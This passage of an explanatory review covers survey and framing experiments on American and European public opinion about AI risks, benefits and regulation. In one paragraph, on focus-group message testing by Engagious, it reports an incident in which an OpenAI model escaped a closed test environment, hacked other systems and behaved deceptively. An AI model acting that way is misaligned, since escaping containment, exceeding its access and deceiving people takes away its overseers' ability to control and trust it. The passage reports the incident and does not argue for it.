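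National trends also give little reason to expect AI's benefits to end demands for regulation. Between April 2025 and March 2026, as more Americans used AI, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it rose from 69% to 74%, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). As with opinions of AI in general, though, a wider change in public mood could be hiding an effect of using AI.

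### Hypothetical costs

All these choices are stated preferences. Respondents don't lose a job or a pay rise by choosing safety in a survey, so the trade-off is easy to accept. Words such as "potentially" make it even easier, because respondents who doubt that regulation would help China can ignore that downside.

The survey questions also leave out the size of the costs. Suppose, for illustration, that strict AI rules reduced income growth from 2% a year to 1.5%. A household earning $80,000 would be $400 worse off after one year, which many people might accept in return for safety. After ten years, it would be earning about $4,700 a year less than it would have without the rules. None of these surveys included a question about a loss like that. A pollster could ask about one and vary the amount at random, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did to value chatbots.

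People do pay some attention to hypothetical downsides. In Fathom's survey, these lowered support for international cooperation by 13 points, and Ehret's participants were consistently more lenient toward algorithms that created jobs. But responding to a downside in a survey is easier than living with it, and respondents who have never lost a job to AI or lived through a serious AI accident may misjudge both sides of the trade-off.

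The objection also applies to real elections. One vote almost never decides the result, so a voter, like a survey respondent, can support strict rules with little personal consequence. Polls may therefore predict fairly well how people would vote on AI regulation, but not whether they would keep supporting it once it affected their pay.

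## What messages about AI's risks and benefits change

Journalists, advertisers and politicians choose which risks and benefits to mention, as pollsters do when they word a question. One journalist writing about AI in schools might describe lessons tailored to each child, and another might warn that pupils will no longer learn to write. Both could be accurate. Emphasis framing means changing opinion by stressing some considerations over others. The usual explanation is that readers give more weight to whatever a message has just brought to mind.

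A message can change how much people worry about AI, how much benefit they see in it, whether they want to use it, and which policies they support. These don't always change together. For example, someone who reads that chatbots can leak private conversations may worry more and want a privacy law, but still find their own chatbot just as useful and keep using it.

### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

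*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They were objecting to warnings about existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Their concern, often called the distraction argument, is that if attention is limited, these warnings leave less of it for discrimination, false information and other harms that AI already causes. Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies.

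Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different things in the same style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. (Not every experiment included all three ratings.)

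The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. Ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms didn't fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. People thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

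One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three of those would pass the usual test by chance even if none were true. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could also be due to chance. Its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

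These results are good evidence that reading about catastrophe does not make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from those harms, because a participant can give both dangers a high rating, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the findings do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

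Participants also saw the headlines once and answered in the same sitting. Outside an experiment, people choose what to read, see similar headlines for years and hear other people dispute them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes, with suitable caution, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

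### Articles for and against AI

The 1,330 Americans whom Palm and colleagues asked about AI writing tools in May 2024 were the control group in a larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. They read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 829 people also read a mock news article about AI's benefits, and 877 read one about its risks. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, public safety and education.

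| Change compared with the control group, on scales from 1 to 7 | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will improve jobs, health care and other areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation of AI | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Belief that science solves problems rather than creating new ones | No clear change | −0.22 |

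(The journal article gives identical figures for the second and third rows, so one pair may be a copying error.)

If the figures for support are right, readers of the two articles ended up 0.91 points apart on whether to develop AI. Reading a single article can therefore create a gap about as large as the one between users and non-users of AI writing tools, at least for a few minutes.

The comparison with the control group is slightly flawed because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skim. The people who remained in the other groups may therefore have been more patient than those in the control group. This shouldn't affect the comparison between the two articles much.

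Shorter messages seem to do less. In an earlier experiment by Palm and colleagues, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some people read a sentence about AI improving lives, some read a sentence that mentioned the end of humanity, and some read neither. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% in the third. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

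### Whether risk messages are stronger

In Palm and colleagues' experiment, the article on risks changed opinions two to three times as much as the article on benefits. This agrees with the experiments on the affect heuristic, where reading about high risks lowered perceived benefit by more than reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk. But the article on risks may have been more persuasive because it described unfeeling robots and surveillance, which are more dramatic than efficient workplaces. Readers may also have heard more about the benefits beforehand. To find out, researchers would need a separate group to rate how convincing each text is, and then compare the effects of texts with equal ratings.

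Not every experiment shows this imbalance. Among the online workers who read experts' comments about AI, favourable comments changed support for using algorithms against illegal building slightly more than unfavourable ones did.

Whether positive or negative messages have more effect also depends on the outcome measured. When Brodeur and colleagues gave people texts about AI and the environment, the negative text lowered people's intention to use AI by 9 points, and the positive text did not change it. But the positive text increased people's preference for an AI thermostat over a traditional one by 11 points, on a scale from −100 to 100, and made them more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. The negative text had no clear effect on either.

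A text's content seems to affect readers' opinions of AI more than its wording does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions used human terms, such as how AI models "think", and others avoided them, but this made little difference to readers' opinions. Another 97 people read extracts from articles about severe dangers of AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed, and the results on whether people might lose control of AI were inconclusive.

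### A public talk at Harvard

A live event gives people more time to consider an argument than a mock news article does. At a roughly hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

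Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a public event before and after it (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). They asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones (40–60% and 60–80%). Because the median is the middle person's answer, it can rise by 20 points when only a few people move up one range. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Of the other 35 people, 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower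 one.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to show a trend.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. People who spend an evening on a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument, so the general public might respond quite differently.

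Without a control group, Kestin and Soares cannot show how much of the change the arguments caused. Some people may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker hoped for, or because they thought harder about the question the second time. About 180 people attended, and those who skipped the second survey may have been less impressed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. At a future event, organisers could survey a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only afterwards. This would show whether answering twice affected people's estimates, but not whether they were being polite.

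### Two-sided messages and lasting effects

Politicians and journalists often present both AI's benefits and its risks. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided messages in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or one by a fictional politician about the economic effects of automation and AI. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

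| Change compared with people who read no statement, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses when giving their reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Are willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points, less than the pessimistic statement did. If its two halves had counted equally, the increase should have been about 2 points, halfway between the effects of the optimistic (−2.6) and pessimistic (+6.7) statements. The larger increase suggests that readers gave the bad news more weight, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

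The statements mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. People who already agreed with a message had less room to shift further toward it.

Support for a policy also led to little action. The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to intervene, but it did not make more people willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

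A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other things to think about. The follow-up could also have missed a small lasting effect. With about 750 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of up to 5 points, so an effect that had shrunk from 6.7 points to 3 might not have shown up.

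Some messages have effects that last for days, as the experts' comments did among the online workers, though having to rate each comment may have made those workers think about it more. Experiments in which people read one text cannot show whether months of repeated messages would have a more durable effect.

### Messengers and concrete examples

Brodeur and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but neither had an obvious stake in AI. Comparing a scientist with an AI company would be a harder test of whether the source matters. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that could make this comparison. It randomly assigned 635 Chinese adults to messages from one of six sources (AI itself, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators)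 about either visible or invisible risks. Zhang has published the data but no results. With about 53 people in each of the twelve groups, the experiment may detect only large differences.

Messages about what scientists as a group believe may be more persuasive than messages from a single expert. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for "socially good" AI, which is easier to support than AI in general.

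Warnings from the people who build AI have persuaded some audiences but not others. Engagious, an American message-testing company, played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions with dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the company replaced these warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Many participants were horrified and now found catastrophic risks plausible.

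A real incident may well be more convincing than an executive's prediction, but this comparison doesn't prove it. The groups were small, Engagious had changed other parts of the script, and it was looking for messages in favour of safety rules.

Messages about concrete harms also did better in a ranking exercise. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The ranking doesn't measure whether any message changed a reader's mind or led anyone to act. It is also relative, so even the lowest-ranked theme could be persuasive on its own.

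Messages may also need to describe concrete benefits to change opinions. Engagious tested an optimistic script that promised rapid improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe many of its claims. This resembles Amodei's remark that people find the promise of curing cancer deceptive. But Brodeur and colleagues' positive text, which described the fairly modest benefit of saving energy in buildings, changed opinions considerably. The two texts differed in many other ways, so a proper test would randomly assign people to read either that AI will transform medicine or that it has shortened the wait for scans at a named hospital.

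### Informing, reassuring or winning support

People who communicate about AI disagree about the goal. Some want to inform the public. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele* (2026), Scheufele, who studies science communication, argues that scientists should explain how they produce, test and revise findings instead of presenting any one finding as certain. By that standard, a message succeeds if people understand AI better, whatever happens to their opinion of it. Battiston and colleagues found that only 24% of people knew that chatbots work by prediction, so public understanding has room to improve.

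Most of these experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate. If someone's estimate of existential risk rises from 50% to 70%, nobody can tell whether the new estimate is more accurate, because the true figure is unknown.

Others want to win support. Trippenbach and colleagues say they hope to mobilise the public behind stricter rules. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) offers advocates ways to "shift the discourse", based on research with 8,255 Americans described in its *Methods Supplement* (2026). In Britain, *UK Compass* reports that, of the arguments for AI regulation it tested, only calls to rein in billionaires' power over technology appealed to both Green voters on the left and Reform voters on the right.

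This kind of research can help honest campaigners, but it measures what persuades people, not what is true or important. Job losses may be a more persuasive topic than extinction without being a greater danger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends vivid stories about people for highlighting AI's dangers. It does not judge whether more concern would be good, and it cautions that the television series *Chernobyl* may have raised too much concern about nuclear power.

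AI companies mostly want to reassure people. Wilkins (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, reports that they are running new advertising campaigns to win back the public, but doubts that these will work. Reassuring people is difficult partly because the companies' own leaders have spent years warning about job losses and worse (Branch, 2026, *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*). Reassurance can also remind people of the danger. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, writes that airlines found it worse to mention a fear people had about them than to keep quiet.

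A company's stake in the answer creates a more basic problem. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's AI is safe, and then sees an advert saying that it is. If companies with unsafe products are just as likely to run such adverts, she has learned nothing and should still think 50%. Now suppose an independent inspector passes 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones. If the company's product passes, the chance that it is safe rises to about 82%:

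(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

By the same reasoning, executives' warnings should be more believable than their reassurances, because a company seems to have little to gain from frightening its customers. But people who suspect that companies call AI dangerous to advertise how powerful it is won't find the warnings convincing either.

Inspections help only if people trust the inspectors. Americans told the Future of Life Institute they would trust university researchers and international bodies, among others, for guidance on AI safety, but one in five said they trusted nobody. In one of Engagious' focus groups, a liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" when she had just heard a list of proposed safety rules.
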